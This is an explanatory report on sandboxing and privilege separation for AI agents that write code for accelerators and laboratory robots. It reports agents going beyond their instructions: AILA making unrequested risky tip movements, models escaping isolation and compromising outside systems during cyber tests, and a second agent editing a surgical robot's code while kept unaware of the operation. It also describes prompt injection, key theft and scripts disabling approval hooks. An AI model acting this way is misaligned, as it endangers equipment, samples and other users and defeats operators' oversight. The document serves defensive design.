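# Sandboxing AI agents that write and run code on live scientific equipment

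## Background: generated code, control systems and containers

Sandboxing a program means running it inside limits it cannot change, so that a mistake in it or an attack through it does as little damage as possible. Laboratories now need to do this for programs that AI agents write. An agent is a language model in a program loop that lets it plan, call tools and write code. Since 2023, researchers have connected agents to pipetting robots, X-ray beamlines and particle accelerators. Some can only choose from prewritten routines. Others write new Python during a session and run it on the instrument without prior review by the facility's software staff. Such code can do things nobody planned for, so facilities both want it and have to contain it.

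A well-documented example is the Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California. The ALS is a synchrotron, in which electrons circle in a storage ring and give off X-rays and ultraviolet light. Beamlines carry this light to experiments around the ring. The Assistant runs on a software framework that Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc designed for agents in control rooms and other places where errors have serious consequences (*Osprey*, 2025).

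### One request, from sentence to plot

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) follows a single request about the ring's insertion devices through the system. An insertion device is a pair of long magnet arrays, above and below the electron beam, that makes the electrons wiggle and emit bright X-rays. Staff tune the light by changing the gap between the arrays. This also disturbs the electron beam slightly, and a physicist may want to know whether the beam returns to the same size when the gap returns to the same value. If the size depends on whether the gap is opening or closing, the device shows hysteresis.

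In four sentences, the user asked for the smallest and largest gap of every insertion device over the last three days, a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, and a plot of beam size against gap. The script was to sample the range at 30 points, wait 5 seconds after each move, and then measure the vertical beam size at beamline 3.1 five times at 5 Hz. Thirty points in each direction make 60 moves and 300 readings per device, or about six minutes of waiting and measuring, not counting the time the magnets take to move. Hellert and colleagues give a total measurement time of about an hour.

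Before any tool runs, the agent reduces the conversation to a short statement of the task, checks each available tool separately for relevance, and writes a complete plan showing which steps use the output of others. For the gap sweep, a small, fast model turned "last three days" into a start and an end date. Another component translated "ID gap" and "beam size" into the exact names that the control system uses. The agent then fetched three days of gap values from the archive.

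The agent wrote Python only at this point, producing three programs: one to find the minimum and maximum gaps, one to carry out the sweep, and one to draw the plot. Each program took three calls to the language model. The first produced an outline, the second a formal description of the results the program must return, and the third the shortest code that would satisfy both. Hellert and colleagues note that asking for the code in a single step can be brittle and lead to over-elaborate programs. Software then checked the text of the code without running it, and the code ran in Jupyter, a notebook system that executes Python and keeps the code and its output together. The programs that found the gaps and drew the plot needed only to read data, but the sweep had to command the accelerator, which requires an operator's approval at the ALS.

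The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. A measurement with an expected result is a sensible first demonstration, because either the beam or the script could have caused a surprising curve.

### How a write reaches the hardware

The sweep program moves magnets by changing numbers in EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which many accelerators and beamlines use. Each number is available on the network as a named process variable (PV). A motor usually has at least two PVs. One holds the setpoint, which is the requested value, and another holds the readback, which is the value the device reports. An EPICS server is a program, often running on a small computer near the equipment, that hosts a set of PVs and communicates with the corresponding motor controllers or power supplies.

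Suppose the script wants a gap of 20 mm. In Channel Access, the older of the two EPICS network protocols, the steps are these:

1. The EPICS library inside the script sends out a search message containing the name of the setpoint PV.
2. The server that hosts the PV replies with its address.
3. The library opens a connection to that server and sends the new value.
4. The server applies whatever access rules and limits its administrators have configured, stores the value and passes a command to the motor controller.
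5. The magnet arrays start to move, and the readback changes as they go.

The script waits five seconds, reads the beam-size PV, which may be on a different server, and goes on to the next point. PVAccess, the newer protocol, works in much the same way. The client also sends a user name and a host name, but nothing in the exchange shows whether a person typed the value, a well-tested scan routine computed it, or it came from code that a language model wrote a minute ago.

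The ALS control system exposes more than 230,000 PVs. The agent's index covers about 10,000 of them, taken from a software library that accelerator physicists already use to organise the ring's equipment. The index limits which PVs the agent finds when it looks up a phrase like "beam size", but it does not by itself limit which PVs generated code can command. A script needs only a PV's name and a network path to its server, and a model can copy a name from an old script or guess one from a naming pattern.

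One wrong magnet setting can interrupt the beam at the ALS. Hellert and colleagues report that any interruption there causes at least 30 minutes of downtime, and possibly several hours, and affects dozens of experiments across more than 40 beamlines. The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a larger synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has the same problem with a few million channels. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, point out that the APS accelerator has no natural boundary between instruments along which to divide an agent's permissions. Every beamline needs the ring, so an agent's mistake there can affect far more than one beamline's experiment.

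### Why let the agent write code at all

For beamlines, Du and colleagues recommend against generated code and prefer fixed tools, in which tested program logic determines the low-level steps and the agent supplies only a few parameters. In one session at an APS nanoprobe, a user looked at overview images of a patterned device and asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface. The agent fitted a line to the interface, computed the centre, and passed the coordinates to a scanning tool in one call. It did not directly control the motors, the shutter or the detector. If the tool checks the coordinates it receives, a mistake by the agent would only lead to a scan of the wrong spot.

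ALS beamline 5.3.1 works in a similar way, although it uses Osprey too. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes an agent that can only combine predefined operations, such as a motor scan or an automatic alignment. The agent submits them to the Bluesky Queue Server, a service that runs experiment plans one at a time, and doesn't access EPICS directly.

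If a user at beamline 5.3.1 requests an experiment that is not on the menu, the request ends with an explanation and perhaps a suggested alternative, and the experiment is not run. The same would have happened with the gap sweep, which is complicated enough to need a custom script but too rare for anyone to have built a dedicated tool. Fault-finding is similar. An unexpected fault has no prepared procedure, so operators have to find the relevant channels, pull the archive data and write an analysis while the machine is down.

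Hellert and colleagues' claim that generated code cuts preparation time by two orders of magnitude, from several hours to a few minutes, relies on their estimate of how long such a job typically takes, not a timed comparison. The beamline 5.3.1 team timed a different task, preparing a set of X-ray absorption scans, and found that an experienced user needed about 4 minutes, while the agent-assisted route took about 1 minute. Because the tasks differ, the two results don't contradict each other. If anything, they suggest that an agent saves the most time on tasks that have no routine yet, for which the code is also untested.

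That advantage shrinks when a task is repeated, because once a generated sweep has worked, staff can review the script and turn it into a tool. The APS accelerator group already works this way when measuring emittance, which describes how tightly packed the beam is. Its agent selects the settings and starts an existing routine, but does not write the scan logic. Du and colleagues consider this more robust wherever a validated routine exists. Osprey still permits an agent to compose control logic and write setpoints directly, so the restriction is the facility's choice.

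Fixed tools do not eliminate generated code entirely. The example tool set for the APS nanoprobe includes one tool that executes whatever Python the agent supplies. A facility that never lets an agent write code that moves a motor may still need somewhere safe to run the agent's analysis code.

### Containers, images and privilege separation

Such code usually runs in a container, a group of processes that share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system) but have a restricted view of its files, processes, network and resources. Docker and Podman are two widely used programs for starting and managing containers. If a generated script meant to delete yesterday's plots has a mistake in a path and deletes everything it can find, running it under an operator's own account would delete the operator's files. A container that exposes only one output folder would limit the loss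 to that folder's contents. A virtual machine, which runs its own kernel, generally provides stronger isolation but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

An image is the stored file system and settings from which a container starts. It might hold a particular version of Python, a plotting library and an EPICS client library. A physicist can start a container from that image on a laptop, a colleague can start another on a control-room server, and both get the same software. (Jupyter adds a small confusion of vocabulary, because it uses "kernel" for the process that runs a notebook's code. That has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.)

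Privilege separation means splitting a system into parts so that each has only the rights it needs for its job. For example, the web page where operators type requests has to authenticate its users, but it does not need to contact a magnet power supply. If administrators give it no route to the control network, an intruder who takes over the page cannot write to a PV directly. Containers are a convenient way to enforce this split, provided that the parts run in separate containers with only the permissions they need.

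### From Coscientist to the ALS

Agents that ran laboratory equipment used containers from early on. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) presented a chemistry agent driven by GPT-4. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, December 2023) described a fuller version called Coscientist. Its planning module could issue a command that ran Python calculations in an isolated Docker container, whose stated purpose was to protect the user's machine from unexpected actions. Another command sent generated code to an "Automation" component, which ran it on hardware such as a pipetting robot or produced instructions for a person to follow.

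In one experiment, the agent wrote a protocol for two palladium-catalysed reactions but used a wrong method name for the robot's heater–shaker. It consulted the documentation and corrected the protocol, which the robot then ran. Chemical analysis found the target products of both reactions. Boiko and colleagues describe the container as protecting the computer, but the robot received its code by another route.

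The ALS system of 2025 divided its software further, running its agent service, web interface and Jupyter execution service in separate Podman containers. Hellert and colleagues report in the *Osprey* paper that the containers are rootless, meaning that they run without administrator rights on the host. Coscientist's container was for calculations, whereas the ALS execution container runs the program that moves the insertion devices, so it must have some route to the accelerator.

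The design has since spread. *Agentic AI as a Middle Layer for Accelerator Control* (Hellert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments at six facilities, including the APS, SLAC in California and the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee. Reichel reports a goal of putting Osprey into accelerator control rooms at seven US national laboratories. The software has also changed. In the version that Du and colleagues describe, a general coding agent runs the model, and the user controls the agent through a terminal in a web browser.

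### Protecting the computer and protecting the instrument

The gap-sweep script could harm the computer it runs on by overwriting files, using up the memory or reading a password left in a settings file. A well-configured container limits these risks. The script could also harm the experiment or the accelerator, for instance by sending a gap in the wrong units, leaving out the five-second wait, or writing to a steering magnet instead of an insertion device. The container does little to prevent this, because the script must be able to write to the gap setpoints to perform the sweep, and a wrong value takes the same path to the EPICS server as a right one.

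Descriptions of these systems sometimes conflate the two protections. Berkeley Lab's summary of the ALS work credits controlled, containerised environments with ensuring that "accidental or unintended operations are prevented". A container can do this for the host's files, but it can't ensure it for the magnets, where the ALS deployment relies on other measures, including operator approval and limits on what code may write. Du and colleagues are more careful, recommending containers and unprivileged accounts for generated code but stating that these do not replace access controls and safety interlocks at the instrument. An interlock blocks or stops an unsafe equipment state independently of the agent's software. For example, a switch can cut a motor's power before the magnet arrays close too far, whether or not the command came from inside a container.

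## Listing what can go wrong and what each failure would damage

Containers and interlocks guard against different accidents. Before choosing either, whoever builds the deployment has to write down which accidents they want to prevent.

Each entry in this list should describe one event precisely enough that someone could stage it. For example, a tester can stage "the script sends 2 mm to a gap setpoint with a lower limit of 14 mm" by running that line against a simulated device, but "the agent misuses the control system" is too vague to test. The entry should also list the event's possible causes, what it would damage, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Causes need their own column because one event can have several. A script might post a password to an outside address because of a careless debugging line or because an attacker planted the instruction. The loss is the same in both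 cases, but only an attacker will look for another route if the first one fails.

The instrument's manual is a good place to start the list. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested AILA, an agent that writes Python to operate an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. They sorted every operation in the microscope's manual into two groups. General operations included setting imaging parameters and moving the tip. Critical ones included laser alignment and factory calibration, where a minor coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They then hid the documentation of the critical operations from the agent. This is weaker than blocking the commands, since a model may still produce a command without having read its documentation, but any facility could sort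 its own instrument's operations in the same way.

### Five things at risk

A manual covers only the instrument. The list also has to cover the host computer, the credentials, the facility network and the scientific record.

The host computer is usually the easiest to repair, because staff can reinstall its software and restore its files from a backup. Damage to it matters more if the machine also runs operator displays or another group's measurements.

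Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove whom it acts for. An agent that uses a commercial model needs at least the key to that service, and a beamline session may also hold a user's login to the data store. Stealing a credential does no damage by itself, but it gives the thief the same access the credential gave its owner.

The facility network means every other machine that the generated code can reach. The code can harm these machines without breaking into them. For instance, a Channel Access client normally repeats its search message until a server answers, so a script with thousands of misspelt names keeps sending search messages that every EPICS server on that part of the network has to process.

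The instrument and the sample belong together in this list because one wrong command can ruin both. Staff can replace a microscope tip, but a sample may be the only one of its kind. Damage to a sample can also go unnoticed. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) notes that contamination in semiconductor manufacturing can pass through several processing steps before anyone detects it.

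The scientific record consists of the data, the notes on how people collected them, and the conclusions drawn from them. A wrong label on a plot is harder to notice than deleted data, which at least leave a gap, and people may build on the mislabeled result for months.

### Bugs and misread requests

Mandal and colleagues wrote 100 tasks to test AILA on a working microscope and gave each task three times to each of four language models, for 300 trials per model. With GPT-4o, the best of the four, 29% of trials failed. Faulty code caused the failure in 21.7% of trials and departures from the instructions in 5.7%. In the remaining failures, the model chose the wrong tool or sub-agent. The other three models failed in 52% to 67% of trials. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be used to predict how often a current model fails.

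When a script crashed, AILA passed the error message back to the model and tried again, up to 20 times. A trial counted as a coding failure only if none of the attempts worked. The 21.7% are therefore failures that anyone could see, but a script that finishes with a wrong number in it produces no error message.

A crash can also cause harm on live equipment. Python executes a script step by step, so a gap sweep that crashes at its fortieth move has already moved the magnets 39 times and leaves them where they stopped. The corrected script then starts from that position.

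*The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) gives examples of loud and silent errors. Kitchin built Claude-Light, a coloured lamp with a light sensor that students can operate over the internet. When he asked a 2024 model for a script to set the green light to half, the script used a class and two functions that don't exist in the instrument's library. It would stop at the first invented name, before it reached the lamp.

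Arithmetic errors don't stop a script. Kitchin asked four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to calculate a quantity from fluid mechanics whose correct value was 109,375. One model got it right, one answered 87,500, and two answered 218,750. When he asked a single model five times, three answers were right, one was ten times too large, and one was a hundred times too large. These models are also outdated, but the sizes of their errors still matter for this list. A limit on a setpoint will probably catch a value a hundred times too large, but may well let through one that is double the correct value.

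Some newer systems ask the model to check its own work before anything moves. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes one at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. The developers tested 20 configurations ten times each on five experiments. In the final version, the instructions for four experiments loaded successfully every time, and those for the fifth, which used several sample plates, had occasional problems. Checking against a set list improved the procedure. Checking without a list was better at catching wrong chemical amounts, but it sometimes introduced a new error by adding water that the experiment didn't need. Successful loading also doesn't show that the chemistry is right, because a robot can load a protocol for the wrong chemistry. The physical robot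 carried out only two of the five experiments in full.

When an agent misreads a request, it writes a program that runs correctly but does the wrong thing. Yanguas-Gil reviews a test on atomic layer deposition, which grows thin films by letting gases into a chamber one after another. Some requests named the gases, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water". Others named only the product, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", so the model had to choose the gases and find the valves that supply them. On a scale from 0 to 1, nine models averaged 0.96 when the request named the gases and 0.82 when it did not. GPT-3.5 lowered the second average with a score of 0.39, but newer models also did worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 0.96 to 0.78 and GPT-5 from 1.0 to 0.93. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

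If an agent chooses wrongly on such a reactor, it opens the wrong gas valve with a valid command. The ALS agent makes the same kind of choice when it matches "ID gap" to a channel name.

### Hostile text and hostile packages

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any document it looks up as text, and it cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. At a synchrotron, the planted text could be in a logbook entry, a comment in an old script, or the name a visiting user gave a sample.

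Kitchin told a model to act as an expert assistant and recommend one of the real instruments on a list. Three sentences in the user's message were enough to make it recommend an imaginary one. In another example, the model wrote a script that printed a row of numbers, saved a second program to disk and ran it. The second program only printed a line of text, but it had all the permissions of the user who started the script. Kitchin points out that such a program could collect the keys to online services and send them somewhere, or trick the user into typing a password.

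He thinks a sandbox and a human reader each solve only part of the problem. The sandbox may block data the code needs, and the reader may lack the expertise or have hundreds of scripts to read.

An attacker can also get in through software packages. Python programs commonly use packages from PyPI, a public registry where anyone with an email address can upload code. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of those names, the next person or agent that follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

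The newest measurement of invented package names comes from Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, which put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist. In Python, the language of most laboratory code, 3.9% to 5.9% of answers contained at least one invented name. The 2024 study that Churilov repeated found that invented names averaged 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The commercial rate has barely changed since then, but the one leading open model in the new test is far below the earlier open-source average.

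All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names appeared on the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The rates come from a preprint by Churilov, a single independent researcher, who has corrected earlier versions' figures down by about a fifth. Churilov did not test agents that can look up whether a package exists, and such lookups could remove much of the problem.

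Two mistakes are likely when an agent installs packages in a laboratory. A widely used Python library for EPICS has the package name pyepics, but scripts import it as epics. An agent that guesses the package name from the import line in an old script would request a different package from PyPI, the public registry. Facilities also write packages for internal use, and if an outsider publishes one under the same name on PyPI, the installer may silently fetch the outsider's version. Hostile code in either package can run as soon as the installation starts, with whatever network access the execution service has. At the ALS, that includes a route to the accelerator. AILA's designers didn't allow installations at all, and when they asked the agent to add an outside Python library, the attempt failed as intended.

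### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can do more than it was asked even when the request is clear, the code works, and no attacker is involved. Mandal and colleagues call this sleepwalking. In one trial, they told AILA, using GPT-4o as its model, only to change the cantilever, but it also made potentially risky tip movements. In another, they asked the agent to take an image and calculate the surface's friction, and it added further actions. The other models did similar things.

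GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 17 of the 300 trials. Mandal and colleagues note that the final result was sometimes correct anyway, so someone who checked only the answer would have missed the extra movements. They suspect the agents were acting from memory instead of following the instructions, an explanation that doesn't require a hidden aim.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, wrongly told that they had no internet access, reached the real systems of three organisations. Both companies had given their models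 hacking tasks, so the incidents don't show how often such failures would happen in laboratory work. Even so, a facility can't assume that an agent will stay inside a boundary unless told to leave it.

### Six example faults

The six faults below use the gap sweep at the ALS as their setting, and they keep their numbers from here on.

1. **A loop exhausts the memory.** A script that fetches archive data keeps adding to a list and never stops. The host computer slows down, or its operating system kills programs to free memory, possibly including some that have nothing to do with the agent. Restarting them repairs most of the damage, but any unsaved measurements are lost.

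2. **A script deletes files outside its workspace.** A clean-up step has a wrong path in it. This damages the host computer and, if the files hold measurements, the scientific record. A backup brings back older files. Data taken since the last backup are gone unless someone can repeat the measurement.

3. **A script sends credentials to an outside address.** The cause may be a bug, planted text or a hostile package. Nobody can recall the copy. Staff can cancel the credential and issue a new one, but that doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done with the old one on the network or at the instrument.

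4. **A script writes an out-of-range value to a permitted channel.** The gap must not close below 14 mm, and the script, having confused centimetres with millimetres, sends 2 instead of 20. If the EPICS server or the motor controller refuses the value, nothing happens. If neither does, the magnet arrays could press on the vacuum pipe between them, and the repair could stop the whole ring.

5. **A script writes an in-range value to the wrong device.** It sends 20 mm, a legal value, to the neighbouring insertion device. The light at another beamline changes in the middle of a measurement. An operator can reset the gap within minutes, but the other group may have lost its data and, if it had only one sample, the chance to repeat the experiment.

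6. **A correct sweep runs while another experiment needs the beam.** Every line of the script is right and every magnet goes where the user wanted. The harm falls on other people's samples, data and beam time. Operators can stop the sweep, but nobody can give back the hours.

Each facility has to work out the damage for itself, because it depends on what else is happening when the fault occurs. Fault 1 is a nuisance on a laptop, but if it kills the sweep program halfway through, it also leaves an insertion device at an unintended gap until someone notices and moves it back.

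The list also shows which faults could go unnoticed. Fault 5 can produce a convincing result. Suppose the script moves the wrong device, then plots beam size against the requested gap without reading back the actual gap. If the wrong device hardly affects beam size, the plot is flat in both directions, which looks like the expected absence of hysteresis. A value sent to the right device that is in range but wrong by a factor of two is just as hard to spot.

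The script in fault 6 contains no mistakes. It is harmful because of a fact about another experiment, which may exist only in a schedule or in a phone call to the control room. Faults 5 and 6 can both pass every software check.

### Physical damage so far

A limited news search found no published case of a language-model agent physically damaging an instrument. This is weak reassurance, because laboratories have little reason to publicise such accidents and the opportunities for them are growing. For example, Anthropic has opened a research preview of a shared specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel, starting with a group of laboratories and manufacturers.

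The nearest case found is in *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, where the Israeli news site ynet retells a Wired report about Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco biotechnology company. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 controlled a robot that injected a gene therapy into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy, after a veterinary surgeon had opened the skull. The researchers had required the agent to submit its plan for approval, fitted a switch that cuts off the motors, and restricted the agent's access to the robot's code.

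During the experiment, the robot's coordinate system developed a fault, and the needle could no longer reach the injection point the agent had calculated. The agent detected the mismatch but did not change the code because it had been instructed not to. The researchers had a second agent make the change without telling it that an operation on a live animal was under way. The mouse survived, and the company says it is recovering well, but no peer-reviewed account has appeared.

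If nobody had noticed the shifted coordinates, a correctly calculated position could have sent the needle to the wrong place, much as in fault 5. The second agent was editing the code of a robot in use without knowing what the robot was being used for, the same kind of knowledge that is missing in fault 6.

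## Separating the agent, the user interface and the execution service

A script can misuse only the rights available to it. The script in fault 3, for example, cannot leak a key that its container does not have. Whoever builds the deployment therefore has to decide which rights each component gets before tightening the settings of any single container.

### Least privilege and the OpenSSH example

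The rule for this decision is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege in question.

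Two other principles from the same paper matter here. Least common mechanism means that users should share as few parts as possible, since each shared part is a possible path from one user to another. Separation of privilege, which differs from privilege separation, means requiring two keys for one action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box.

OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, is the classic case of privilege separation. Its server needs root rights, meaning full administrator rights, to check passwords and start a session for any user. It also has to process data from strangers before it knows who they are, and a bug in that code could hand an intruder the whole machine. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described the remedy in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003):

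1. A small monitor process keeps the root rights and starts a second process without them, confined to an empty directory.
2. The second process handles all the traffic with the stranger.
3. When it needs something privileged, such as a password check, it sends the monitor a request from a short, fixed list.
4. The monitor does the check itself and accepts each kind of request only at the proper stage of the login.
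5. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process that has only that user's rights.

An intruder who exploits a bug in the second process ends up in an empty directory with almost no rights. The intruder cannot gain access by falsely reporting that the password was correct, because the monitor does not rely on such messages. Under this design, about two-thirds of OpenSSH's code could run without root rights.

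At a synchrotron, the agent service is like the OpenSSH process that handles untrusted network input, because the text the agent reads may contain planted instructions. The execution service is like OpenSSH's monitor, since it holds the rights over the magnets. But the monitor accepts only a few fixed requests, whereas the execution service accepts whole programs, so it can't use a request's type to decide whether to allow it.

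### What each service needs

For the gap sweep, a sensible division of rights would look like this:

| | Agent service | Interface service | Execution service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Needs conversations, the channel index and finished results. Must not be able to change the write limits or the log. | Needs its own web pages and finished plots. Must not see the other services' settings. | Needs an empty folder for each run and read-only input data. Must not be able to change earlier runs or its own start-up files. |
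| Credentials | Needs the key to the language model. Must not hold a control-system identity with write rights. | Needs a way to check logins. Must not hold the model key. | Needs at most a control-system identity for the current run. Must not hold the model key or anyone's login. |
| Network routes | Needs the model provider, the channel index and the execution service. Must not reach EPICS servers. | Needs the operators' browsers and the agent service. Must not reach the execution service or EPICS servers. | Needs the data archive and a gateway to the control system. Must not reach the internet. |
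| Instrument rights | None. | None. | Reading by default. Writing only during an approved run, and only to the channels that run needs. |

Two of the three gap-sweep programs only read data. A facility can therefore run two execution services, one for analysis and one for programs that write to the equipment, so that a buggy plotting script never runs in a container that is allowed to move a magnet.

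Approval is the hardest function to assign to a service. If the execution service relies on the agent service to report that an operator approved a script, a hijacked agent can report an approval that never happened. The execution service needs proof that it can check itself, such as a signature over the exact text of the script, made with a key the agent service does not hold. If the interface service holds that key, an intruder in that service can both enter a request and approve it. A facility worried about this could collect approvals on a separate control-room screen, which again applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle.

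### Osprey's Jupyter deployment

*Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (2025), the preprint of the gap-sweep paper, describes the ALS containers as having "strict separation of privileges". An older edition of Osprey's *Container Deployment* guide shows how the framework sets up such containers. The interface service is Open WebUI, a ready-made chat page. A service called pipelines runs the agent. Two Jupyter containers execute code: jupyter-read for analysis and jupyter-write for commands to the machine. The ALS adds its own services, including a database and the tool that finds channel names.

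A request passes from the browser to Open WebUI, then to pipelines, and then to one of the Jupyter containers. This path is close to the division in the table, but in the published template the services also share a network, folders and a file of secrets.

All services join one container network, osprey-network, and can reach each other by name. Open WebUI needs to reach only pipelines, but it can also connect to jupyter-write. An intruder who had taken over the chat page would then have to get past only the Jupyter server's own login. Jupyter normally creates a random access token when it starts, but a start-up script can switch this off, and the template sets neither a token nor a password. An administrator can test the login by trying to start a Python session on jupyter-write from inside the Open WebUI container, which should fail. A better arrangement uses two networks, one for the chat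 page and the agent and one for the agent and the Jupyter containers, so that the chat page has no route to Jupyter. The newer edition of Osprey's *Container Deployment* still requires a single shared network definition.

The template also mounts the Jupyter service's host folder inside jupyter-read. The folder contains a start-up script, a copy of the application's source code, and the settings for both the read-only and the write-enabled Python environments. The mount lacks the read-only flag, so if jupyter-write mounts the same folder, a script in the read container could change a file that the write container executes at its next start. File ownership may prevent this, especially under rootless Podman, where an ordinary user inside the container is usually a different user on the host from the folder's owner. Adding the read-only flag is simpler than relying on file ownership. Another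 mount exposes the folder of executed scripts, so a faulty script might overwrite the record of earlier runs.

A file called .env holds the secret keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and CBorg, Berkeley Lab's gateway to commercial models. Each service's template determines which variables its container receives. The example template for jupyter-read passes on a time zone, some paths and the proxy settings, but no model key, so a script that printed its whole environment would not reveal one. Withholding the keys from this container is right, but one extra line in the template would be enough to expose a key.

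The configuration labels one container "read_only" and the other "write_access", but it shows no difference in their network routes. If jupyter-read can reach an EPICS server to read a gap, a script there could open its own Channel Access connection and try to write a new gap value. The label can't prevent this, so the write has to be blocked by restrictions on the software the script can use, by the EPICS server, or by a gateway in front of the server.

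### The network binding before version 0.10.7

Each Osprey service also opens a port on the host computer so that people can reach it. Up to version 0.10.6, Osprey bound these ports to 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface of the host, so any machine that could reach the host could try to connect, including to the port for jupyter-write. Someone who got into that Jupyter server could run Python code with the container's rights, bypassing the agent, its plan and the operator's approval.

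Since version 0.10.7, services bind by default to 127.0.0.1, so they accept connections only from the host. The developers told users of earlier versions to stop all Osprey containers immediately, update, and redeploy from scratch to apply the new default. They also advised replacing any API keys set as environment variables and considering a security scan of machines on public networks. They did not mention any actual break-in. This advice covers the computer and the credentials, but a facility that exposed a write container should also search its data archive for setpoint changes that cannot be traced to an operator or approved script.

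An administrator can still open the ports with an `--expose` option, for example on a shared laboratory server with logins and a firewall. Even without this option, container ports may be exposed on Linux hosts running Docker versions before 28. Docker warns that with certain firewall settings on these hosts, a machine on the same local network could reach ports that nobody had published.

### The 2026 version puts the parts back together

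The 2025 papers describe a pipeline built with LangGraph, a library for arranging model calls and tools in a set sequence of steps. The June 2026 documentation describes a different design, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, plans the work and calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common interface through which an agent finds and uses tools offered by separate servers. Version 2026.5.0, the release after 0.11.5, is dated 28 April 2026 on PyPI. Anyone assessing a running deployment should first ask which version it uses, because a diagram from the 2025 papers may no longer apply.

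According to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, a tool call now passes through hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs before the call and that can block it. It then goes to an MCP server, which uses a connector to reach EPICS. Containers have become optional. Osprey's *Installation & Setup* states that the core agent workflow does not require them, and the quick start by Hellert and colleagues launches the agent from a project folder, where it has the same rights as the user's account.

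Osprey's *Containerize a Project* gives a recipe for running the assistant and its web terminal in a single container. The recipe configures Python execution to use the interpreter in the same image, and it stores executed scripts in the same container. This indicates that the generated code runs there too, which would put the agent, the user interface and the execution service in one container.

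The recipe runs everything under an unprivileged account, because Claude Code refuses to run as root with its permission prompts turned off. It also keeps the .env file out of the image, so people who receive a copy of the image don't receive the keys. But the start command loads the whole .env file into the container's environment. Unless Osprey strips the keys before it starts a script, any script that reads its own environment and has a network route out can cause fault 3.

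The hooks have the same weakness. The main switch that allows or blocks writes is a line in a settings file in the project folder. If generated code runs under the same account as the agent, and that account can edit the file, a script can turn writes back on. Using an unprivileged account protects the container's system files but not the files that account owns. Builders should therefore give the settings and hooks a different owner and run generated code in its own container. The new version of Osprey still supports additional service containers, so builders can do this without abandoning it.

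The recipe's start command also publishes the web terminal with `-p 8087:8087`. Docker normally opens a port written this way on every network interface, and the new localhost default applies only to services started with `osprey deploy`. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:8087:8087` instead limits the terminal to the local machine.

### Hellert's four safety layers

*Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026), the abstract for a conference poster in May, proposes four independent safety layers and describes them as implemented in Osprey. The public evidence is stronger for some layers than for others.

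1. **Isolated code generation.** The model produces only text, inside a sandbox, and never accesses control-system interfaces directly. This matches the 2025 pipeline, in which the model wrote a script and another service ran it. In the newer version the model can call a tool that writes to a channel, although the hooks and the MCP server stand between that call and the magnet.

2. **Human approval of plans, code and writes.** This layer has the clearest record of use, since the ALS required an operator's approval for all write access during the gap sweep. In the newer version, approval is a setting for each tool. A facility can always require it, let Claude decide when to ask, or skip it. Hellert and colleagues nevertheless advertise mandatory human approval for every hardware write, so a facility should look up the setting in its own deployment.

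3. **Checks at run time.** All writes pass through one interface that enforces a channel allowlist, value limits and a maximum rate. The architecture overview documents checks on the value, the step size and whether the channel is writable. It doesn't mention a maximum rate, and the hook that checks the limits covers only the dedicated write tool, not scripts.

4. **Isolated execution and networks.** Scripts run in restricted environments behind gateways that divide the network. The 2025 papers document the containers at the ALS. Osprey also claims network-level isolation for control rooms, but its published template has one shared network, and there is no public description of the gateways or their rules.

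Whether the layers are independent also needs checking. If the approval and limit checks run as hooks in the same container and under the same account as the generated code, they share a point of failure, and one script could disable several layers at once.

### The confused deputy

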